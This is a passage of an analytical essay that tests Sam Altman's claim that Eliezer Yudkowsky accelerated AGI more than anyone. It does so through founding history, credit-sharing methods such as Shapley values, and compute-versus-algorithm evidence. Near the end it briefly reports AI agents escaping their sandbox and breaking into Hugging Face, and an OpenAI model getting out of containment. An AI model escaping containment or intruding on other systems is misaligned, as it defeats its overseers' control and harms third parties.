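These reasons are compatible, since Altman could have been excited by AGI, thought it inevitable and wanted to keep it away from Google. But each reason suits the audience he gave it to. He stressed Google to Musk, who feared Google, and the danger of one man's control when Musk was suing him. He credited Yudkowsky only once, in a post about Yudkowsky that either flatters or embarrasses him, so that reason deserves less weight than one Altman has repeated to different people over ten years.

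Altman's description of his mood in 2015 changed the most. When Stratechery asked about his personal motive in 2025, he said AGI would be exciting and valuable if people could make it a good force in the world, and that he had believed this since before 2015. In 2015 he had written that a good outcome was possible but was not "the default case". Both accounts can be true, since an ambitious person may find a project more exciting because it is dangerous. But the 2025 account gives Yudkowsky little part in the founding. If Altman started OpenAI because he had wanted to work on AGI since he was a student, the warnings were at most an extra reason.

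In the same interview, Altman described OpenAI as part of a plan he already had for Y Combinator to support difficult technology and research. The firm had started funding companies that worked on nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. OpenAI was one of six research projects, and he got drawn into it gradually. This suggests that Altman would have backed some kind of AGI laboratory even if nobody had warned him about superintelligence, though it might have been an ordinary start-up. The warnings do more to explain why OpenAI began as a non-profit, and why Altman wanted a safety board whose consent would be needed, as a "second key", before the laboratory released anything dangerous. They also help to explain why Musk, who believed in the danger, gave at least $38 million.

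Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her OpenAI history *Empire of AI*, that concerns about rogue AI were part of the company "from the very beginning". That supports the general idea that such warnings shaped OpenAI, but she doesn't trace the concerns to Yudkowsky there.

In another 2025 interview, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years*, Altman explained how OpenAI had recruited so many of the best researchers for less money than its rivals offered. He said the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because the idea was heretical at the time, which put off 99 per cent of people and left only the talented and original ones. He did not mention Yudkowsky, but he had made a similar point about DeepMind in his 2023 remark, when he wrote that AGI had been far outside the Overton window.

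This answer could support Altman's claim about Yudkowsky. If OpenAI recruited from the small number of researchers who took AGI seriously, it mattered who had persuaded them to, and Yudkowsky had spent fifteen years trying to persuade people. But others had too, including Kurzweil, Legg and Bostrom, and the success of neural networks after 2012 was probably more convincing to working researchers than any of them. Altman didn't say what had persuaded the recruits.

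No later interview or testimony has come to light in which Altman repeats the credit he gave Yudkowsky in 2023, and no other founder has confirmed it. So statement 3 depends almost entirely on one post, which Altman wrote more than seven years after the event and probably meant partly as a taunt.

### Whether statements 1 and 3 are true

Statement 3 is unproven, and "critical" is probably too strong. Altman wanted to fund work on AGI anyway, feared that Google would get there first, and had learned about the danger at least partly from Bostrom. Musk had heard about it from Hassabis and Bostrom, and was angry with Page. If Altman had never read Yudkowsky, he would still have had most of the reasons he gave Musk in May 2015.

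The claim is more plausible when compared with a world in which Yudkowsky had never written about AI. Bostrom's book might have come out later or been weaker, DeepMind might have been smaller, and Thiel might have been less interested. OpenAI might not have started in 2015, or might have started as an ordinary company. Altman may have had something like this in mind. But even then, Yudkowsky was one of several people who influenced the founding indirectly. Bostrom has at least as good a claim to have been critical to OpenAI's founding, since Altman and Musk both recommended his book before they founded it.

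Statement 1 is probably true if "us" means the people who founded, funded or joined companies that aim to build AGI. Yudkowsky very likely influenced Legg and Thiel, and Altman includes himself. Many of Yudkowsky's readers later worked for these companies. If "us" means the founders of OpenAI, the evidence doesn't support "many". Altman is the only one of the five known to have named Yudkowsky as an influence, and he was probably interested in AI before Yudkowsky wrote the essays that made him known.

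## What "accelerated AGI more than anyone" would have to mean

Altman's ranking (statement 4) doesn't follow from his three grounds. To support it, he would have to estimate how much time events such as the introduction to Thiel brought AGI closer by, and then divide that time among everyone who took part.

### A difference between two dates

The simplest definition of acceleration compares two dates:

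acceleration = expected arrival of AGI without the person − expected arrival with the person

If we expect AGI in 2035, and would have expected it in 2036 had Yudkowsky never worked on AI, then he has accelerated it by a year. Someone who delayed AGI gets a negative number. If someone did both, we subtract the delay from the acceleration.

Both dates are forecasts, because AGI did not exist when Altman wrote. If AGI might never arrive, an average date makes no sense, and it is better to use the date by which AGI is as likely as not to exist. Deciding what "without the person" means is harder. We could imagine removing only the introduction to Thiel, or everything Yudkowsky wrote. Removing more would probably make the effect larger, but it would also make it harder to know what the world would have been like. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "has done more", which suggests that he meant everything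 Yudkowsky did.

This definition concerns the date AGI arrives, not the pace of research. Somebody might speed up research for two years without changing that date, if the researchers then had to wait for better computers.

### Why an earlier laboratory need not bring an earlier AGI

Suppose Yudkowsky brought the start of a laboratory forward by two years. AGI would come two years sooner only if it depended on a fixed amount of work that only that laboratory could do. But laboratories hire people who already have jobs. Sutskever worked at Google before he joined OpenAI, and would presumably have gone on studying neural networks there, with plenty of computers. OpenAI added only the difference between what its researchers did there and what they would have done elsewhere. That difference could still be large, since OpenAI made bets that the researchers' previous employers had not made.

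A leading company can also speed up its rivals or discourage them. OpenAI's success alarmed Google into moving faster, which adds to the acceleration. But in an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, made public by Musk's lawsuit and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman described a step that he thought would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models. He thought it also "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". If he was right, OpenAI held some of its competitors back.

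Progress may also have to wait for computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this. They measured AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. In the model, ability depends on the computing power used in training ("compute") multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too. A version in the appendix also counts the researchers, and in words it comes to this:

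growth in ability = k × [growth in training compute + r × ((1 − a) × growth in experimental compute + a × growth in researchers)]

Here k is how strongly ability responds to compute and better algorithms, and r is how strongly the algorithms respond to research effort. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much researchers matter relative to experimental compute. In the main version a is zero, so adding researchers has no effect, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of ability. Using 2025 trends and OpenAI's spending forecasts, Whitfill and his colleagues calculated that AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033. If compute kept growing at its old rate, that would happen in 2029. If they are right, a new laboratory brings AGI closer only by increasing the amount of compute in use.

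However, they only assumed that compute is the bottleneck. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and examines how many of them researchers could still have found under a legal limit on compute. It concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which suggests that people with ideas matter a good deal. One calculation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts compute at about two thirds of research spending. If the rest goes to researchers and the companies divide their money sensibly, *a* would be about one third.

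So a laboratory founded two years early probably brings AGI forward by much less than two years. Founders who raise a lot of money can speed it up more, because they can buy compute. The roughly $2 million that DeepMind got from Thiel's firm in 2010 would not have bought much compute.

### Ways of sharing credit

Suppose a group of people together brought AGI forward by a year. We could measure one person's counterfactual contribution by working out how much of that year would be lost without that person. This is the same subtraction as in the definition of acceleration.

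Counterfactual contributions don't have to add up to the total. In *Shapley values*, the researcher Nuño Sempere (2019) imagines that Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project fails if either doesn't give, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 15, and together they get credit for 30 units when only 15 exist. Counterfactual contributions can also add up to less than the total. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, and each has a counterfactual contribution of zero. This is called overdetermination, where each of several causes was enough on its own and removing one changes nothing.

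Courts have the same problem. If two people light separate fires that merge and destroy a house, each can say that the house would have burned down anyway. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a weaker requirement. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, quote them as saying that a condition can be necessary "because it is required to complete this set", meaning a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Either fire, with oxygen and dry timber, is enough to burn down the house, but the oxygen and timber are not enough without a fire, so both fires are causes. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, revived and corrected the idea, calling it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider it an improvement on Hart and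 Honoré.

The test counts only factors that actually contributed to an outcome, not those that would have produced it if events had gone differently. Wright and Puppe describe a woman who swallows a lethal poison but is beheaded with an axe before it takes effect. The poison would certainly have killed her, but the axe caused her death. Similarly, Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel without help, but he actually reached him through Yudkowsky. The introduction therefore passes the test as a cause of DeepMind's funding, as does the flight that took Hassabis to California.

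This makes the NESS test useless for a ranking, because it identifies causes without measuring how much each contributed. Wright would even count a smaller shareholder's votes as a cause when a larger shareholder on the same side had enough to win alone. He and Puppe insist that which causes were more important is a separate question from whether they were causes. The law also separates the two questions, for instance by limiting a defendant's responsibility when the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway.

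Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because changing one vote changes the result. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

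Chockler and Halpern's measure seems closer to how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments with a game in which groups had to count triangles. The measure was better than a simple counterfactual at predicting how participants assigned responsibility. Altman may have judged in a similar way, from a rough sense of who mattered, without calculating dates. But the measure doesn't divide responsibility into shares of one whole, since the eleven voters' scores add up to nearly two.

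Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the person knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and he dies. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has all the responsibility for the death, but each marksman has a tenth of the blame. If Yudkowsky accelerated AGI by introducing two people at a conference, how much we blame him should depend on what he could have expected to come of it.

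The Shapley value does divide the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a game with several players. We imagine the parties joining a project one at a time and give each of them whatever their arrival adds. Since that depends on who came earlier, we average over every possible order. For n parties, the value of party i is

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

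where S runs through every group that leaves i out, |S| is the number of parties in it, and v(S) is what that group achieves by itself. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group arrives before i.

Sempere prefers Shapley values to counterfactual contributions because they always add up to the total and give equal shares to two parties who could stand in for each other. They also give nothing to a party who never adds anything, and the credit for two steps together equals the sum of the credit for each. The Shapley value is the only formula with all four properties. It gives Alice and Bob 7.5 units each, and Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

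### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers but resembles DeepMind's situation. Some founders, an investor and the person who introduces them together bring AGI forward by 12 months. Without the introducer, the founders and the investor would still have met with a probability of 0.7, so they would bring AGI forward by 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 months on average. No other combination would bring it forward at all.

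If we remove either the founders or the investor, we lose all 12 months. If we remove the introducer, we lose 12 − 8.4 = 3.6 months. The three counterfactual contributions add up to 27.6 months, more than twice what the group achieved.

Each party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three could join. The introducer adds 3.6 months in the two orders where the introducer joins last and nothing in the other four, for an average of 7.2 / 6 = 1.2 months. The founders add 12 months in the two orders where they join last, 8.4 in the one where they join second after the investor, and nothing in the other three, for an average of 32.4 / 6 = 5.4 months. The investor's average is the same as the founders'.

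The table also shows the result if the founders and the investor could never have met without help, which would make the probability 0 instead of 0.7.

| Months of credit | Counterfactual (0.7) | Shapley (0.7) | Counterfactual (0) | Shapley (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 12 | 5.4 | 12 | 4 |
| Investor | 12 | 5.4 | 12 | 4 |
| Introducer | 3.6 | 1.2 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 27.6 | 12 | 36 | 12 |

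An introducer who says the same few words at a party gets more than three times as much credit when nobody else could have made the introduction as when someone else might have. People who disagree about Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind may agree about everything he did and disagree only about how likely it was that someone else would have made the introduction.

Suppose the founders and the investor need an introduction, and two people are equally able and willing to make it. Each introducer's counterfactual contribution is zero, because the other would have stepped in, but together they contribute the full 12 months. The Shapley value gives 1 month to each introducer, 5 to the founders and 5 to the investor. Under the NESS test, the answer depends on who actually made the introduction. If both did, both are causes, and Chockler and Halpern would give each a responsibility of 1/2. If only one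 did, the other is not a cause, just as the poison was not.

Sempere gives a similar example about AI. Ten people separately copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it, and the first release does all the damage. Counterfactually, none of the ten makes a difference, so nobody seems to have done any harm. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the harm. If several writers could each have interested the founders of AI companies in AGI, the same reasoning applies to them, and Yudkowsky could deserve a share of the credit even though the companies would have started without him.

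### Objections to the Shapley value

The Shapley value can give bad advice to someone deciding what to do. If Bob has already given his $1,000, Alice can complete the joint project and do 15 units of good, or do 10 units with a project of her own. She should complete the joint project, but her Shapley value there is only 7.5, so maximising it would lead her to choose the worse option. Critics of Sempere's view have pointed this out, and some suggest treating Bob's gift as part of the background, which makes Alice's value the counterfactual one again. The objection matters less for Altman's remark, because he was giving credit for the past, not deciding whether to make an introduction.

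*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" approach when people cooperate, but the people who brought AGI closer were often not cooperating. DeepMind and OpenAI competed for staff, and Yudkowsky thought OpenAI should not have existed.

A more serious problem for a ranking is that the result depends on how we count the parties, as Sempere admits. In one of his examples, a charity reminds people to get vaccinated, and its Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party. If we count the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although nobody has done anything differently. Similarly, if we replace "the founders" in the invented example with three people, all of them necessary, the introducer's share drops from 1.2 months to 0.72, while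 the founders' combined share rises from 5.4 to nearly 8.5.

The method also requires knowing what every possible group of candidates would have achieved. Ten candidates for greatest accelerator form 1,024 possible groups, nearly all of which correspond to histories that never happened.

### Computing power and ideas

We can still compare the candidates roughly by asking what has driven progress and who supplied it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs: computing power, algorithms and data. Researchers have recently tried to work out how much each contributed, especially the first two.

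*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 language models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounts for about a third of the differences in performance across all the models, according to a Shapley calculation, and for 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the very best models, according to a separate calculation. Over the same period, algorithmic improvements shared across the field raised performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have.

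The figure for the best models probably overstates the importance of compute. In the data, the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years. At the safety report's rate of about five times a year, it would have grown about 25-fold. The comparison exaggerates how fast the leading models' compute grew because it starts from one of Meta's Llama models, although OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 was already out. The data also end before the release of most models that reason at length before answering.

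*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives algorithms a larger share. It reports that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about sixfold a year. The two multiply, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for about 44 per cent of the combined growth. But nobody has measured algorithmic progress precisely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes an estimate of fourfold a year based on Meta's Llama 2 models, with a margin of error that runs from no progress to tenfold.

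Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the two inputs are hard to separate. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations since 2012. Most innovations saved little compute, except for the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that almost every large language model now uses. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In the smallest experiments, a transformer with all its later refinements needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM. The advantage grew with scale, and they estimate that by 2023 the switch to the transformer alone had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, this was 72 per cent of all the algorithmic gains they could account for.

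Their largest models had under 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. The factor of 352 is therefore an extrapolation that depends heavily on the slope they measured. If the factor is roughly right, the transformer was a great discovery but would have been much less useful without the people who built and paid for enormous computers.

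### Other candidates

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, has a much stronger claim to have accelerated AGI than Yudkowsky does. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 352-fold reduction in the compute needed is equivalent to a little over four years of growth. The paper would have brought AGI forward by that much if nobody else had found anything as good. Somebody probably would have, since the paper extended a technique that other researchers were already using, and it might have taken them only a year or two longer. The paper also had eight authors. If all eight were indispensable and the paper brought AGI forward by one year, the Shapley value for each of them would be only a month and a half.

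AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition system by Hinton and his two students, made technology companies willing to pay for this kind of research. But to some extent this too would have happened without them, because a group in Switzerland had already won image recognition contests in 2011 with neural networks running on graphics chips. Of the three, Sutskever perhaps has the best claim to having accelerated AGI, because he also co-founded OpenAI and argued early for using far more compute.

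Every other candidate depended on the makers of AI chips. Nvidia, the largest, sold graphics chips for video games and in 2007 released software that let scientists use them for other calculations, years before AI was an important market. Without the chip industry, AGI would hardly be in sight. But "anyone" presumably means a person, and no single engineer or executive was indispensable to the whole industry. Also, most of the growth in compute came from people buying more chips and running them for longer, rather than from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, at about 32-fold in ten years, while fourfold annual growth in compute comes to about a million-fold over the same period.

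If the claim depends on who was hardest to replace, founders and investors have a stronger case. Hassabis started DeepMind, the first well-funded company to aim openly at AGI, and he was harder to replace than Yudkowsky was as the person who introduced him to Thiel. Musk invested in DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI.

Altman may have the best claim of any individual, although much of it rests on what he did after the remark. He proposed OpenAI, raised the money for its largest models and led it when it released ChatGPT. Willison recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT, and Altman announced it as "an early demo". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a figure that the number of people working at AI laboratories has since grown by roughly 140 per cent a year. Google may have been only months behind, so the release alone may not have brought AGI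 much closer. The money and computers Altman gathered before and after it probably mattered more.

### Whether an introducer and writer could come first

Under either method of dividing credit, an introducer who works only through a founder can get at most as much credit for the company as the founder, because the introducer adds nothing if the founder is missing. The two tie in the invented example when the probability is 0. So if Hassabis was essential to DeepMind, Yudkowsky can't rank above him for helping it get funded.

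Yudkowsky could still rank first overall if he influenced several companies. Suppose he made the introduction for two companies like the one in the example, with different founders, and that the effects can be added together. He would rank above the founders of either company if the chance that each would have managed without him was below 50 per cent by the counterfactual method, or below 40 per cent by the Shapley value. At the example's 70 per cent, he would need to have helped four companies by the first method and five by the second. The historical evidence suggests that DeepMind would probably have found money without him, and that he was not critical to OpenAI. Musk and Thiel also each funded both companies, so Yudkowsky's influence was not unusually broad.

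Altman claims that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", which would be another way to accelerate it. A writer who influences thousands of people slightly may have a larger total effect than any founder. But most recruits are easier to replace than founders. In Sempere's example, a job is worth 100 units of good and has three suitable applicants. The organisation that created the job gets credit for 75 units, and each applicant gets credit for about 8. A writer who inspired one of the applicants deserves only part of those 8. Yudkowsky's influence would count for more around 2010, when few people took AGI seriously and a company might not easily have found a substitute for someone he had inspired.

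We could also imagine that Yudkowsky had never written anything, and credit him with every later effect his work had on Legg, Thiel, Bostrom and their readers. This gives him the most credit, and perhaps it is what Altman had in mind. But we would have to credit other writers in the same way. Yudkowsky took much of his early picture of the singularity from the novelist Vernor Vinge, and Brockman traced his interest in AI to Turing. Turing, who also helped to found computer science, would then be well ahead of Yudkowsky.

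Yudkowsky might come first if we measured acceleration per hour of work or per dollar spent. In Sempere's vaccination example, the charity achieves far less than the government but pays about 40 cents per vaccination, while the government pays more than $18. An introduction at a conference takes almost no time or money, and if it brought AGI forward by even a week, few engineers could match that per hour of work. Legg might, since he brought Hassabis to the conference. But Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more", which is a claim about total effect rather than efficiency, and by any reasonable measure of the total, several other people had done more.

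## Whether the remark shows that warnings speed up AI

People who quote the remark often want it to prove that those who warn about AI bring it closer. The remark could prove this only if Altman is right about Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's case is typical of warnings in general.

### Altman as a witness

Altman counts himself among the people Yudkowsky got interested in AGI, and no one is better placed to know, although people do misremember why they took up a subject. He has less direct knowledge of what motivated OpenAI's other founders. He heard what people said at the dinners in 2015, but he couldn't know everything the others had read or what privately influenced them.

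Altman isn't known to have had any part in DeepMind's funding. He was running Loopt in 2010, so he presumably heard the story later, perhaps from Thiel. The story was right, which counts slightly in favour of his other grounds. But nobody can observe who accelerated AGI most, so his opinion on the ranking is only as good as his reasons for it.

Musk's lawyers argued for much of the 2026 trial that nobody should believe Altman. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that former board members testified that they had removed him in 2023 over concerns about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said he did not always tell the truth. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that the lawyers used such testimony against him in cross-examination. Altman said "I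 believe so" when asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

Most of these accusations concern dealings with colleagues in which Altman had something to gain. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao reports a more relevant complaint from Anthropic's founders, who thought Altman told people what they wanted to hear. But Yudkowsky can hardly have wanted to hear this remark. The testimony is a reason to trust Altman somewhat less in general, but only weak evidence that he invented the remark.

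Hindsight is a bigger problem. Altman wrote more than seven years after the decision, when OpenAI was famous and Yudkowsky was among its fiercest critics, so any link between them would have seemed more striking than it did in 2015. Musk's explanations show how much a founder's account can change. In April 2016 the New York Times wanted his response to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called fears of AI "hysterical". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes Musk's reply. He wrote that people should approach AI cautiously and prevent any one company or person from controlling it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Ten years later he told a jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had insulted him.

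Altman also had reasons to tell this story, since he seems to have enjoyed the irony and the story made OpenAI look like a product of concern about AI. He wrote only one line, so he had little room to add "among others". His word "critical" can mean indispensable or just important, and in court he also called Musk, OpenAI's biggest early backer, a "critical contributor".

### How far the remark should change anyone's mind

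The usual way to measure the strength of a piece of evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the remark if the claim is true ÷ chance of the remark if the claim is false

We update the odds we gave the claim beforehand by multiplying them by this ratio. If Altman was equally likely to write the remark whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and we have learned nothing. Hindsight, self-interest and the one-line format all push the ratio towards 1, because each could have led him to write the same words even if the claim were false or exaggerated.

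The numbers in this table are invented. "Before" means before reading the remark or any other evidence about the claim.

| Claim | Chance of remark if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky persuaded Altman to take AGI seriously | 5% | 1% | 5 | 50% | 83% |
| He helped DeepMind get funded | 4% | 2% | 2 | 30% | 46% |
| He was critical in the decision to start OpenAI | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 20% | 27% |
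| He accelerated AGI more than anyone | 2.2% | 2% | 1.1 | 2% | 2.2% |

Someone who thinks Altman would almost never exaggerate can use a higher ratio. A ratio of 10 raises the probability that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI from 20 to 71 per cent. But Altman is not known to have repeated the credit in any later interview or testimony, which is also evidence. Suppose the chance of this silence is 50 per cent if Yudkowsky was critical and 90 per cent if he wasn't. Combining this with the table's ratio of 1.5 gives a ratio of about 0.83, which lowers the probability from 20 to 17 per cent.

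### The argument that warnings backfired

The larger argument has four premises:

- (a) Yudkowsky helped cause DeepMind and OpenAI.
- (b) He did so by warning about AI.
- (c) The two laboratories brought AGI closer.
- (d) Nothing else he caused offset this.

Therefore, the argument goes, warnings accelerated AI.

Premise (a) is true of DeepMind, but only in the sense that Yudkowsky made a useful introduction. It is plausible but unproven for OpenAI. Most people who use the argument defend (a) at length and assume (b), though (b) is the weaker premise.

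Yudkowsky did three things that might have helped start a laboratory. He argued that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, argued that it would be dangerous, and introduced people to one another. Only the argument about danger is a warning. Kurzweil spent years telling readers how powerful machines would become, with much less alarm, and a conference host can introduce a founder to an investor without warning either of them.

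The introduction is the best documented of the three in DeepMind's case. Neither Thiel nor the other early prospect, Gammon, is known to have been attracted by the danger. Musk may have been, but he heard about the danger from Hassabis.

The founders' emails show that the danger of AI mattered at OpenAI, but Altman and Musk could have learned about it from Bostrom's book. So we can't be confident that the warnings that influenced them came from Yudkowsky, and the help we can confidently trace to him wasn't a warning.

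A defender of (b) could reply that any warning about AI's danger also tells people about its power. That is a fair point, but people could have learned about its power from enthusiasts. A warning adds to what enthusiasts do when it persuades people they hadn't, or when it leads someone to build AI to stop somebody worse from building it first. OpenAI's founders gave the second reason in their emails.

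The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, reaches the same conclusion as the four-premise argument without relying on either laboratory. He thinks people who announced that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. This is possible, and it would apply to many more people than Yudkowsky. But Marcus blames the claim that AGI is coming soon, which people can make without warning of any danger. He also thinks forecasts of imminent AGI were badly wrong and that the companies have yet to deliver it. On his view, the forecasters mostly sped up spending and military use, which are different from the arrival of AGI.

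### Whether the laboratories brought AGI closer

Premise (c) is probably true, though the effect was smaller than the laboratories' fame suggests. The founders' emails show that OpenAI's early staff would have worked on AI anyway. In February 2016 Brockman listed what recruits and candidates were earning or had been offered elsewhere. One had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, another had an offer from DeepMind, and a third, Ian Goodfellow, was at Google.

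Competition for these researchers may still have accelerated the field. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 each, then raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch to fend off counteroffers. Rising pay attracts students and researchers from other subjects. The staff's work together probably mattered more. Sutskever told Musk that month that AI still needed key ideas, which come from top people, and that large computing clusters were worth having but less important. If he was right, OpenAI mattered mainly because it brought such people together.

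### Lost time and added safety

Premise (d) conflates whether warnings accelerated AI with whether they did harm. Only delay can offset the acceleration, because better safety research doesn't make AGI arrive any later. But safety research also counts when judging whether the warnings did harm. Many people argue that warnings accelerated AI and then speak as though they had shown that the warnings did harm.

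AI companies have delayed some of their work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay, and waiting before anything has gone wrong is roughly what the risk writers asked for.

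We don't know how much of this Yudkowsky caused. OpenAI paused after one of its own models got out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, and might have paused even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence. Yudkowsky's recent campaign has at least reached politicians. A congressman held up the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress in January, according to a post of the same name marking the book's first year (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). A few weeks' delay is small compared with an acceleration of even one year, but a law or treaty could cause a much longer delay.

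On safety, the obvious point in Yudkowsky's favour is the research field he helped to found. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, treats him and Bostrom as the two main figures of its formative period in the 2000s, when it acquired research centres, online communities and a shared vocabulary. He has at least as good a claim to have founded this field as to have founded either laboratory. Hao cites estimates that AI safety funding from effective altruists passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

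However, some of the safety field's work made AI more capable. Hao writes that several of OpenAI's most profitable lines of research began as safety projects. These included human feedback, code-writing systems, and scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how much a model will improve as developers add data and computing power. Scaling laws help researchers foresee dangerous abilities, but investors can also use them to estimate what their money will buy.

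### Whether less careful people would have built it

The main reply to the charge of harm is that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, and Yudkowsky helped make sure it was people who knew the danger. This reply holds only if other builders would have been less careful, if the people he influenced stayed careful under competition, and if their care was worth more than the time lost by AGI arriving sooner.

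Without DeepMind and OpenAI, many of the same researchers would have worked for Google and Facebook, which were probably less careful, at least about extinction. Google's Larry Page is said to have dismissed the danger, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg ridiculed it. But OpenAI's founders planned for disaster from the start. By November 2015 Altman intended to write a board veto over dangerous releases into the bylaws and to mention it in employment contracts.

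Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher who in 2019 opposed commercialising its work, makes a version of this reply. Days after Altman got his job back in 2023, Achiam called Altman's record on safety far from perfect but much better than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed a financial stake in OpenAI. He was also comparing Altman with other possible chief executives, a narrower comparison than one between OpenAI and a world without it.

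OpenAI was founded out of fear of uncontrolled AI, but its care has not survived competition very well. Its board removed Altman in 2023, but employees protested and he was back in five days. The company completed its conversion to a for-profit in October 2025. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, a swarm of its AI agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Amodei said smaller incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that OpenAI was slow to admit what had happened and that its first account understated it. Nobody has shown that haste caused the break-in, and the same thing could happen at a company that wasn't rushing.

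The companies themselves now say that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that shared standards are needed so that careful developers don't fall behind. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals held to comparable standards. This argument is also convenient for a leading company, since common rules would bind its rivals too.

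Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much caution gets lost. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days. The difference may partly reflect how long he thinks one company can wait when others don't, although he also calls the 14 days an experiment.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, questions whether even the announced caution amounts to much. No outsider saw Anthropic's original schedule or can check when training starts, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. It had also warned investors before its stock market listing that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. But the post also reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and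 had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. If that is true, the company gave up a real advantage for the sake of caution, which a builder who dismissed the danger as hysteria would have had no reason to do.

An invented example shows how the remaining condition works. Suppose careless builders would produce AGI in 2036 with a 28 per cent chance of disaster, or in 2035 with a 30 per cent chance, because alignment researchers would have had a year less. Careful builders who finish in 2035 then reduce the risk overall only if their care lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. If competition leaves a quarter of that care in place, all of it together would have had to lower the chance by more than 8 points. Somebody who thinks alignment is fairly easy may find that plausible, but Yudkowsky doesn't, because he thinks no builder's care is anywhere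 near enough.

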